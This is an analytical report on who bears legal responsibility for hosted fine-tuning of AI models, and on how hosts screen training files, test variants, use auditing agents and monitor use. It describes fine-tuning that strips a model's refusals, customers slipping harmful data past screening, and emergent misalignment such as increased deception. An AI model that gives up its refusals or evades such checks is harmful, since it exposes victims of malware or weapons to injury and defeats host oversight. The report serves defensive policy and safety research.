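Under the broad AI law Colorado passed in May 2024, a company became a developer if it built an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one. A modification was substantial if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups of people. The amount of computation didn't matter, so a lender that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand biased loan decisions could have qualified, while a company that ran a very large job without creating such a risk would not have.

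Colorado replaced that law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. The new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

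The idea of substantial modification survives in a different form. Under the new law, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* sets it out, a company can become a developer in three ways:

- It develops or sells a covered tool.
- It develops a component that is meant, marketed, configured or contracted for use in a covered tool.
- It intentionally and substantially modifies an automated decision-making tool so that the tool becomes a covered one.

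The modification rule therefore now depends on what the company uses the system for. The support assistant answers questions about invoices and makes no consequential decisions, so the law doesn't cover it, even if fine-tuning has removed its refusals. If the firm retrained the assistant to decide who gets credit, the firm would probably become a developer as well as a "deployer", meaning a user of the tool. The new law drops an earlier exception for small deployers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

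The host could also be a developer of the credit tool, since it made a component. But Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* explains that developers must supply documentation only for a tool that someone marketed, configured, contracted or sold for such decisions. This duty probably doesn't cover a host that sells general-purpose fine-tuning, unless its contract mentions credit decisions. The word "configured" is harder to apply, because training on loan files does configure a model to assess loans, but the host may never have looked at what the files were about.

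Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says the new law also changes how companies share liability, which matters to hosts. The 2024 law provided for joint and several liability, so each responsible company could owe the full amount. The new law uses comparative fault, which divides the amount according to each company's share of the blame, and it limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so people harmed by a decision can't sue under it themselves, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

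### Bills in Congress

Two of the bills pending in Congress bear directly on fine-tuning. One would determine who pays for harm, and the other would regulate the developers of the largest models. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems. It was introduced in the Senate in September 2025 and was still with the Judiciary Committee in June 2026. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue a developer for a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken "all possible care".

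A deployer is a company or person that uses or operates the system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* states that a deployer is treated as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. The bill text published by the committee limits substantial modification to deliberate changes by a deployer that were "not authorized or reasonably anticipated". The ordinary meaning of the term is broader and might well include fine-tuning.

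A developer that sells fine-tuning authorises customers to change the model and then makes the change for them. The support firm's fine-tuning job would therefore not be a substantial modification, and the host would remain liable as the developer of the variant. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* adds that a use the developer intended doesn't count as a substantial modification. If the developer hasn't specified the intended use, a court can infer it from how and to whom the developer distributed the product.

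The position is less clear for a customer that trains on hate speech in breach of the host's rules. The host authorised fine-tuning in general but not that file. The host could argue, as under the EU's Product Liability Directive, that it never agreed to the change, but it did accept the file. A customer that deliberately hid harmful examples from the host's screening would have a much weaker case than one whose archive happened to contain bad advice.

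The bill would also let a deployer ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Most hosts of closed models are large companies that a victim can find and sue, so courts might often dismiss the claim against the support firm. The firm could still be liable as the developer of the assistant if a court treated the whole product as an AI system that the firm had built, whether or not it had fine-tuned anything.

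#### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

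The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model using 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Fine-tuning that "the developer applies" also counts toward the threshold. The support firm initiates a training run when it creates a fine-tuning job, but the job uses far too little computation to qualify, and counting the host's original training as the firm's own would be a strained reading. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

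The bill has three levels of duties:

| Level | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on models and safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a public risk framework and yearly audits |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

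The FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing hosted fine-tuning. A frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a model that is new or has a "substantial modification". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. One of its examples is "enabling a new fine-tuning capability". The report must include the results of the assessment, any restrictions on the model, and the extent to which the developer used outside evaluators.

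The developer would therefore have to assess the service when it opens fine-tuning for a frontier model. Adding reinforcement fine-tuning to a service that had offered only supervised fine-tuning could require another report. A single customer's job within an existing service normally wouldn't, because it doesn't change how the developer deploys the model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue more detailed criteria, which could cover variants that behave very differently from their base model.

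The rule is harder to apply when a cloud company runs the service. Customers fine-tune GPT-5 on Microsoft's service, but OpenAI must report because it is the frontier developer. The two companies would have to agree on who does the testing.

A separate rule gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights. This clearly covers hacking and might also cover a customer that got prohibited examples past the host's screening, although the host would reply that it had authorised the job and changed the weights itself. Breaking the reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

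Shakeel Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that specifically govern frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, would do the same. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because outside evaluators could certify themselves. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. He also says the draft preserves state common law on liability, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone harmed by a fine-tuned variant could then still sue under ordinary state negligence law, and the court would have to decide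 whether the host, the customer or both had been careless.

Neither Anthropic's draft nor any rival seems close to passing. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a joint safety bill before the November election.

### The support assistant under each law and bill

| Law or bill | Status | Support firm | Host that developed the base model |
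|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Not a developer | Responsible for the variant as a derivative, if the base model is covered |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not a frontier developer | Reports on the model and on incidents, if the base model passes 10²⁶ operations |
| California AB 2013 | Applies since January 2026 | Probably a developer; posts information about its training data | Posts information about the base model's training data |
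| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not a frontier developer | Much the same as under SB 53 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No duties, because the assistant makes no consequential decisions | No duties for this use |
| AI LEAD Act | Pending in the Senate | A deployer; liable as a developer only if it makes an unauthorised change, misuses the system, or counts as the assistant's developer | Liable as a developer if the variant is defective |
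| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | Not a frontier developer | Assesses and reports on the fine-tuning service, if the base model passes 10²⁶ operations |

### What happens when a small variant does harm

These laws and bills base responsibility on the amount of computation used, on whether someone has substantially modified the system, or on each company's role, which determines its liability. The results differ when a small fine-tuning job causes serious damage.

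Suppose a customer trains a frontier model on 6,000 examples and the variant stops refusing requests for malware. A criminal uses it to attack a manufacturer, which loses $2 million. The loss is far below the $1 billion that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require for a catastrophic risk, and SB 1047 also addressed much larger disasters. Colorado's law doesn't apply, because the variant made no decision about a consumer. Only the AI LEAD Act might give the manufacturer a claim against the host. The manufacturer would still have to convince a court that the variant was defective and that the criminal's own actions didn't relieve the host of responsibility.

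If the same variant helped someone build a weapon that injured 60 people, the original developer could have faced a fine under SB 1047 if it had failed to take reasonable care. SB 53 would require an incident report, and the developer might face penalties if it had ignored its own published framework. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would make the customer a developer, because fine-tuning on 6,000 examples is still a very small training run.

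A company can often work out whether it will cross a computation threshold before it trains anything, so the threshold is a sensible way to identify the few companies that can build a frontier model. It is a bad way to judge a fine-tuning job, since small datasets can change a model's behaviour considerably. SB 1047 partly avoided this problem by making the original developer responsible for all fine-tuning jobs below the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept a computation threshold but have no comparable rule about derivative models.

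A test of substantial modification can take account of what the fine-tuning did to the model. But a company often can't apply the test in advance, and what it covers depends largely on which changes the legislature counts as substantial. Colorado's 2024 law concerned discrimination and its successor concerns consequential decisions, so neither would have covered a fine-tuned model that had only lost its refusals. The 2024 test was also limited to foreseeable risks, so a customer whose harmless-looking training file had a surprising effect could have argued that nobody would have predicted it.

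Liability by role has no minimum size, and it gives the host a financial reason to test variants before anyone gets hurt. But it depends on lawsuits, and a victim has to discover that fine-tuning was involved and then show that the variant was defective. Most of the evidence is on the host's servers, and the host may retire the model before the case begins.

### Sparing small customers and holding the host responsible

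Lawmakers have mostly defended exemptions for small companies on grounds of cost. The California committee added a revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the legislature later raised it from $100 million to $500 million. For the support firm, a legal opinion on whether it was a developer would cost far more than its $51 fine-tuning job. A better argument for exempting customers who use hosted fine-tuning is that they can't do much of what a developer's duties require. The support firm can't inspect the weights, change the training code or secure the servers.

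Company size is still an imperfect guide to danger. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A small customer can also try to remove a model's safeguards. The AI LEAD Act handles this better than a revenue threshold because it can treat customers as developers if they intentionally misuse the service, while sparing those that use it as intended.

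The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* defends developer liability as a way to encourage safe systems by holding companies "accountable for their choices". A host chooses which models to offer for fine-tuning, which files to accept, and whether to test each variant. It can also spread the cost of testing and insurance across thousands of customers. If the host were not responsible, the customer would be the only company with a reason to look for weakened refusals, and it is badly placed to find them.

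The argument is much weaker for mistakes that only the customer could recognise. If the support firm's file contains an outdated refund policy, the host can't know that the assistant's answers are wrong. Making the host pay for these mistakes would raise prices for careful customers, and might lead hosts to restrict fine-tuning to large businesses they had vetted. Comparative fault, which Colorado adopted for a different problem, would suit these cases better. A court could assign most of the loss from a false refund promise to the support firm, and most of the loss from malware to a host that had never tested whether the fine-tuned model would write it.

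## How developers screen customers, data and finished models

OpenAI tests every fine-tuned variant for harmful answers before the customer can use it, and Microsoft runs a similar test. Google's guide to tuning Gemini doesn't describe a safety test, and Amazon mentions its automated tests in a list of error messages. The four companies' fine-tuning guides don't report how many dangerous jobs the checks catch or how many harmless ones they reject.

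A host has to look for customers who want a model without safeguards and for those who, like the support firm, may weaken the safeguards by accident. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a way to protect models during training, states that hosted fine-tuning places "complete responsibility for ensuring safety on the service provider". This claim is closer to the truth for weakened refusals, because only the host can step in at every stage from upload to use. It goes too far for an outdated refund policy, which no host could recognise.

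The table covers checks before release. Microsoft's entries come from its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Amazon's entries come from AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* and concern Anthropic's models on Bedrock.

| Host | Uploaded file | Finished variant | Pass threshold | If the job fails | Appeal |
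|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rejects "unsafe" files; its guide lists no categories | Tests 13 categories | One per category; numbers unpublished | Blocks the variant and names the failed categories | None described |
| Microsoft | Checks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm | Tests the same four categories | Fixed by Microsoft; numbers unpublished | Stops the job, names the categories and doesn't charge | None described; customer can change the data and resubmit |
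| Google | No safety review described | Optional evaluation; customer chooses the measures | No safety threshold described | No safety block described | None described |
| Amazon | Automated tests against Anthropic's terms | No test described | Unpublished | Returns an error that doesn't identify the material | Contact support |

### Who may fine-tune, and which models

The first check concerns the customer's account and purpose. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so it now accepts only organisations that already use it. Microsoft has kept GPT-4o training open only for current customers, as davevoutila announced on Microsoft's blog. These rules help to wind down old products, but they reveal little about whether a customer is trustworthy, since an organisation that fine-tuned a model last year may still be careless. Microsoft also approves each customer for GPT-5 fine-tuning, which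 could be a check on trustworthiness, depending on what it asks them. The tuning guides from OpenAI and Google don't describe any identity check.

AWS tells public-sector customers using Amazon's Bedrock to confirm that the model's developer permits their intended use before they start building. Restrictions vary by developer and include limits on surveillance, facial recognition, predictive policing and automated decisions about people. Some are absolute, but customers can ask the developer for exceptions to others. This step catches customers that openly propose a prohibited use, but not those that lie about their purpose or whose legitimate projects make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

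A customer can add its own check. Microsoft says that on its platform a "Foundry User" can train a variant, but only an owner can deploy it. The support firm could have an engineer run the training and a manager review the test results before the variant reaches the public.

The host also decides which models customers may change. OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised fine-tuning, and nothing newer. Offering only weaker models limits the damage even if every later check fails. But a weaker model can still produce a false refund promise, and the restriction keeps the best models from customers with good reasons to adapt them. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain the choice, so safety may have had little to do with it.

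A host can also fine-tune test variants of a model before offering it to customers for fine-tuning, but the tuning guides from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google include no results from such tests. OpenAI states in *Safety checks* that it checks all fine-tuned models, but it runs those checks on customers' variants after training.

### Reviewing the uploaded file

Once the support firm uploads its conversations, an automated classifier can scan them. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, often with a score for severity or confidence. Microsoft stops a job before training if it finds harmful content above a set severity level. A review at this point takes few resources and can keep plainly prohibited material out of training.

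Classifiers that screen training data can reject unpleasant material that a customer has a good reason to use. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that wanted to fine-tune a model to classify text. Microsoft had already given the organisation permission to change its content filters, but the fine-tuning check rejected its data for violence. Ayala wrote that the application needed the flagged examples, so removing them was no solution. The permission didn't help because Microsoft's fine-tuning checks don't use a customer's own filter settings.

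The support firm could run into the same trouble. In a few of its 20,000 conversations, a furious customer will threaten the staff or a desperate one will mention suicide. The employees may have responded very well, and their answers may be among the most useful in the file.

Some of OpenAI's customers complain that they can't find out why their fine-tuning files were rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer insisted that a rejected file was clean and asked OpenAI to explain. Another objected that the platform could block a dataset a month after accepting it. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer had run the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged almost nothing, but the fine-tuning platform still refused the file. Outsiders can't verify these accounts because they haven't seen the files.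 But whether or not a rejection is justified, a firm that doesn't know which of its 20,000 conversations caused it has no sensible way to fix the problem.

Stanford HAI pointed out in its 2024 brief that harmless-looking data can change a model's behaviour, so even a perfect reading of the file would not be enough. A reviewer could correctly find nothing dangerous in the support firm's conversations and still approve a job that weakens the model's refusals.

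### Protecting refusals during training

The host runs the training, so it can try to prevent the damage. The simplest method is to mix refusal examples into the customer's data, but when Qi and colleagues tried this, it undid only part of the damage.

Adding refusals to a customer's training data is inexpensive. If a host added 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens each to the support firm's 10 million tokens, the job would grow by 1%, or 17 cents per pass at Microsoft's lowest advertised price. A more serious problem would be an assistant that refuses too much. An overcautious model might treat a software customer's question about how to kill a frozen process as a violent request.

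OpenAI's guide doesn't mention adding refusals to customers' fine-tuning jobs. It suggests that a customer whose fine-tuned model fails the safety tests use OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour to work out what training data to add. This leaves the fix to the customer, who is less able to make it than OpenAI. The support firm, for example, has no collection of dangerous requests, so it would have to write one and upload it to a platform that screens files for dangerous content.

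Researchers have been working on methods that the host would apply itself. *Antibody* (2026) does so in two stages. Before customers get access, the host gives the model extra safety training, using one set of harmful prompts with refusals and another with compliant answers. During the customer's job, it limits how much harmful examples can influence the model. Methods that reduce an example's influence can be written in a general form:

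θ_new = θ − η · Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, which shows how each of the model's weights affects the error on that example, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every example in a batch the same wᵢ. A defence can give a lower wᵢ to examples that seem harmful, so the model learns less from them. *Surgery* also acts during training, but works through "attention sinks", tokens that draw a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning.

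These methods don't require the host to accept or reject a file, so customers face fewer wrongful rejections. *Surgery* assumes that the host cannot separate harmful examples from harmless ones beforehand. But if a method wrongly treats a good example as harmful, the variant might learn less from it, and the customer wouldn't know why.

Both papers also study files in which some of the examples are harmful. The support firm's file may contain none, in which case a method that only reduces the influence of harmful examples would not help. The extra safety training in *Antibody* might help more, because the host does it before seeing any customer's data.

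Developers can also make smaller adjustments to the weights during fine-tuning. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, this reduced GPT-4o's usefulness only slightly, but it failed with reckless medical advice, so a developer that did this for every job would still have to test the finished models.

### Testing the finished variant

After training, OpenAI tests the fine-tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, violence, threats, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, self-harm, instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive data, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and looks for harmful answers, using the same approach as for its base models. Microsoft also says that when a customer pauses a training job, the partly trained checkpoint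 becomes available only after a safety evaluation.

These tests can show that a harmless file has weakened a model's refusals, which a data review would miss. The results depend on which categories are tested. Microsoft's four categories do not include malware or weapons, though a request about either could involve violence. OpenAI's category for illicit acts should cover both. Neither company lists deception, the behaviour that rose most consistently in the comparison of emergent misalignment across open models. General test questions can also miss misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

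OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests too, while Google leaves more of the testing to its customers. The sample code in Google Cloud's guide evaluates a tuned model's fluency, so clear instructions for making malware would score well.

Chance also affects the result. Suppose a host asks 100 questions in a category and blocks any variant that gives more than five harmful answers. A variant that would give harmful answers 4% of the time in the long run has about a 21% chance of failing, while one with a long-run rate of 8% has about an 18% chance of passing. Asking more questions would reduce both errors but cost more. The two companies don't publish how many they ask.

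#### Auditing agents

A more thorough approach is to have an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training file, the base model and the fine-tuned variant. The agent could read examples, ask both models the same questions, run a set of 330 harmful prompts, and write code. It chose what to look at next and finally gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

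The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models in eight malicious ways and five harmless ones, and had the agent audit each result 20 times. They then chose a cut-off score above which a job counted as malicious. A lower cut-off catches more malicious jobs but also flags more harmless ones, so they compared versions of the agent at the same false-alarm rate.

| What the agent could use | Malicious audits detected, at 1% false alarms |
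|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| Training file | 23.1% |
| Training file and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| Training file, questions to both models and standard harmful prompts | 35.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The agent caught more than twice as many malicious jobs with all its tools as with the training file alone, which supports testing the fine-tuned model as well as reading the training data. But more tools did not always help. A version with every tool except the ability to run code detected only 4.2% of the malicious jobs.

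A likely reason for such jumps is that the researchers used only five harmless jobs. They audited each one 20 times, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits, and one or two high scores can force them to raise the cut-off. Real customers' files are much more varied than five datasets, so a host should expect its own false-alarm rate to differ.

Pooling several audits worked better. Egler and colleagues had a second agent review the results of ten audits and make the final decision. With access only to the file and the two models, this method detected 49.4% of malicious cases without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same access. The absence of false alarms is again based on five harmless jobs.

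Some of the harmless jobs got high scores for good reasons. A variant trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. The agent also got a harmful answer from a variant trained on Alpaca. Flags on these jobs are false alarms if the aim is to catch malicious customers, but they may be correct if the aim is to keep unsafe models out of use. The support firm would want to know if its own variant had a problem like that.

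A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The pooled version costs more because it needs at least ten audits, and the version with all tools also costs more. A $1 audit would add about 2% to the cost of the support firm's $51 job. But an audit can cost more than a very small job. Stanford HAI reports a job that cost less than 20 cents and still removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. A host that audited every job would have to charge a minimum fee or absorb the loss on jobs this small.

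Egler and colleagues don't consider their agent ready for commercial use, because it misses about half of the malicious jobs. It would already be useful as one of several checks, since a simple test of the fine-tuned model with standard prompts did much worse.

### Why most flagged customers would be innocent

Even a much more accurate screen would mostly flag innocent customers, because malicious ones are probably rare. Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are malicious. A screen that catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 18 malicious jobs and about 200 innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but any host that knows its own can do the same calculation.

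The screen flags 18 of the 20 malicious jobs. It also flags 2% of the 9,980 innocent ones, which is about 200. Of roughly 218 flags, 18 are correct, or about 8%. In general, the share of correct flags is

P(malicious | flagged) = md / (md + (1 − m)f)

where m is the share of jobs that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With m = 0.002, the false-alarm rate matters most:

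| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Malicious jobs flagged | Innocent jobs flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| 56.2% (the auditing agent with all tools) | 1% | 11 | 100 | 10% |

Better vetting of customers lowers the share of flags that are correct. If identity checks kept out half of the malicious customers, the screen in the first row would flag nine malicious jobs but still about 200 innocent ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The host would be safer overall but would have even less reason to treat a flag as proof of bad intent.

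#### Human review

A host shouldn't ban customers automatically when a flag has an 8% chance of being right, but it could have people review the flagged jobs. At half an hour each, reviewing all 218 would take one person 109 hours, or nearly three weeks of work. A large company could afford that, and reviewing all 10,000 jobs would take 5,000 hours. But the reviewer would see about eleven innocent jobs for each malicious one, and might start approving flagged jobs out of habit.

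A second automated check could reduce the work. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 16 of the malicious jobs and only four of the innocent ones flagged. In practice, the two checks would probably share some mistakes. For example, both would likely flag a file of violent text meant for training a classifier.

Reviewers also need records of the evaluation, but Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable", and doesn't store training data in connection with its evaluations. This protects customers' confidential data, but a reviewer can't tell from the verdict alone whether a variant narrowly missed the threshold or failed badly. Likewise, a later investigator couldn't tell whether a variant had passed narrowly or easily. A host could solve part of the problem by letting a rejected customer share its training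 file and test results for an appeal.

#### Rejected customers

A rejection can delay an innocent customer's product and waste their work. Microsoft doesn't charge for training when its checks block the job. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a refund.

In the public forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a variant of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety tests even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. The customer was told that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, and that they might have to wait a day or two before retrying. The fault was evidently not in the customer's data. A public forum is a poor substitute for an appeals process, especially for a company that doesn't want to discuss its training data publicly.

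Customers who retrain often are more likely to have a job wrongly rejected at some point. If the support firm ran a new job every week and each had an independent 2% chance of being falsely flagged, it would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag within a year. In practice, false flags would be less random because similar files tend to get similar results. Most customers might never be falsely flagged, while a few with unusual but legitimate data might be flagged every time.

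The host's response should depend on the result of the check. If the support firm's variant refuses harmful requests less reliably, the host can block that variant, explain which tests it failed and offer to retrain it with refusal examples. Suspending the whole account would also shut down the assistant that the firm's customers already use. Suspension makes more sense when a reviewer finds evidence of intent, or when the customer keeps submitting the same dangerous job after a clear explanation.

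### Filters and monitoring during use

After release, the host's separate filters can still block harmful answers from a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Google Cloud always blocks child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information in Gemini's outputs, and lets customers set the thresholds for four other kinds of harm. By default, Microsoft filters prompts and answers for the four categories it tests before release, for protected material, and for attempts to hijack the model through its prompt. Customers can configure these filters too, so a customer who has weakened a model's refusals can also loosen the filters on its answers.

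Monitoring can detect patterns over days that a filter, which checks one message at a time, can miss. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. Customers can attach an anonymous identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can block one person without shutting down the whole product. OpenAI can't currently reverse such a block, even if it was a mistake.

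The models in OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning are all older than GPT-5, so this process, as OpenAI describes it, wouldn't cover their variants. Some other monitoring evidently exists, since Fraser and colleagues got a warning while testing variants of GPT-4o-mini.

Google also uses classifiers to look for abuse. When they detect something suspicious, Google Cloud may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, have employees read them, and ask the customer for an explanation. Serious or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. But customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt from this prompt logging by default. That may suit companies with confidential data, but the type of contract is a poor indicator of whether a customer's fine-tuned model still refuses dangerous requests.

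Amazon's monitoring on Bedrock varies by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with some exceptions, and keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's closed models for the same period. Amazon's Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers can fine-tune, aren't listed among the models whose traffic is kept, though automated detection may still apply to them. If Amazon suspects a violation, it emails the customer and may suspend the customer if it doesn't reply. The support firm should therefore make sure somebody reads email sent to the address on its account.

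Amazon may run classifiers on the inputs and outputs of models customised through its Nova Forge programme and hosted on SageMaker. AWS promises in *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* that no person reads these inputs and outputs and that SageMaker doesn't store them. Amazon may also charge for a request that fails because the model's answer broke the rules.

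Google and Amazon keep the most extensive records for powerful new models, which customers mostly can't fine-tune. That is reasonable if the main worry is what a model can do. It makes less sense if the worry is that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, because a fine-tuned variant of an older model may have lost some of its built-in protection and may also get less outside scrutiny.

#### Exemptions for approved customers

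Some customers need content that the standard checks would block. OpenAI has a special access programme for the life sciences, where legitimate questions can resemble dangerous ones. AWS announced in *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) that approved customers could adjust Nova's moderation settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Customers cannot change the protections for children and privacy. At launch, the option covered Nova Lite and Nova Pro in one US region.

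AWS's announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning. This matters because, as Ayala's case shows, a customer may be allowed to handle violent text in its product but unable to train on it. A host that approves a sensitive use should extend the approval to the training data and replace the variant's standard tests with ones that suit that use. A crisis helpline, for example, needs a variant that can talk about suicide, so the host should test how well the variant responds to someone in danger.

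## What the contracts require, and what they cannot transfer

OpenAI's contract makes customers responsible for their training data and for any product they build on a variant. OpenAI promises to keep the data confidential and to pay certain copyright claims. If fine-tuning weakens the support assistant's refusals and a victim of malware sues OpenAI, the contract lets OpenAI recover the cost from the support firm. But the contract can't determine which company is the model's provider under the AI Act, and it doesn't bind the victim.

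OpenAI's current services agreement dates from 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Unless otherwise noted, the clauses below come from the version OpenAI published in May 2025. They have probably changed little, since OpenAI's agreement for US federal agencies, which the government approved in April 2026, repeats most of them word for word.

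### Who owns the data and who may use the variant

The support firm keeps its rights in what it sends to OpenAI, and it owns what the model writes. OpenAI may use this material only to run the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI needs the firm's explicit agreement to use it to improve OpenAI's products. The federal agreement is clearer about fine-tuning, which it allows "solely for the benefit and use of Customer".

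Neither agreement specifies who owns a variant. The better reading is that the firm owns its conversations and the assistant's answers but not the variant, which it may use for as long as OpenAI offers it. One clause gives customers no ownership of any part of the services, and the variant can't run without OpenAI's weights. The firm could still argue that the variant is "output", which the contract defines as output from the services based on the customer's input.

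A 2024 Google clause, reproduced in the Japanese guide *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, promises the customer "sole access to use" its fine-tuned Google models. This matters for privacy as well as competition, because a rival that could query the support firm's variant might get it to repeat details from the training file. In 2026 Google Cloud replaced the term "Fine-Tuned Google Model" with "Modified Google Model" and changed the definition, so customers should check that the current promise covers their method of training.

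### What the customer promises

The support firm guarantees that it has every right, licence and permission it needs to send its data to OpenAI. Google Cloud's public-sector agreement makes the customer responsible for any consents and notices that Google needs to process the data. People who wrote to the firm about a lost password probably didn't expect to help train a model. The firm therefore has to check its privacy notice and its contracts with business clients, which may forbid it to share the clients' messages.

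The firm's guarantee that it has the rights to the data doesn't make the upload lawful. If the firm was wrong, the people whose data is in the file have still lost control of it.

OpenAI's customers also may not break the law, violate other people's rights or "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A customer that trains a variant in order to remove its refusals clearly breaks the last rule. The support firm probably doesn't, because bypassing something usually implies intent. Google's rules name particular harms, which ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists as including non-consensual intimate imagery, and deception about democratic processes or harmful health practices.

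OpenAI's agreement bars customers from using its models' answers to develop competing AI models, with an exception for fine-tuning on OpenAI's own service. This could cause trouble for customers who leave. If the support firm had a large GPT model write some of its example answers and now takes the file to Google, the exception no longer applies. An assistant that answers questions about invoices hardly competes with OpenAI, but a general support model that the firm sold to other companies might. The firm should keep a record of which answers a GPT model wrote.

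### Who pays when somebody sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI indemnifies API customers if a third party claims that a model's output infringes its intellectual property. The services agreement does not cap this indemnity.

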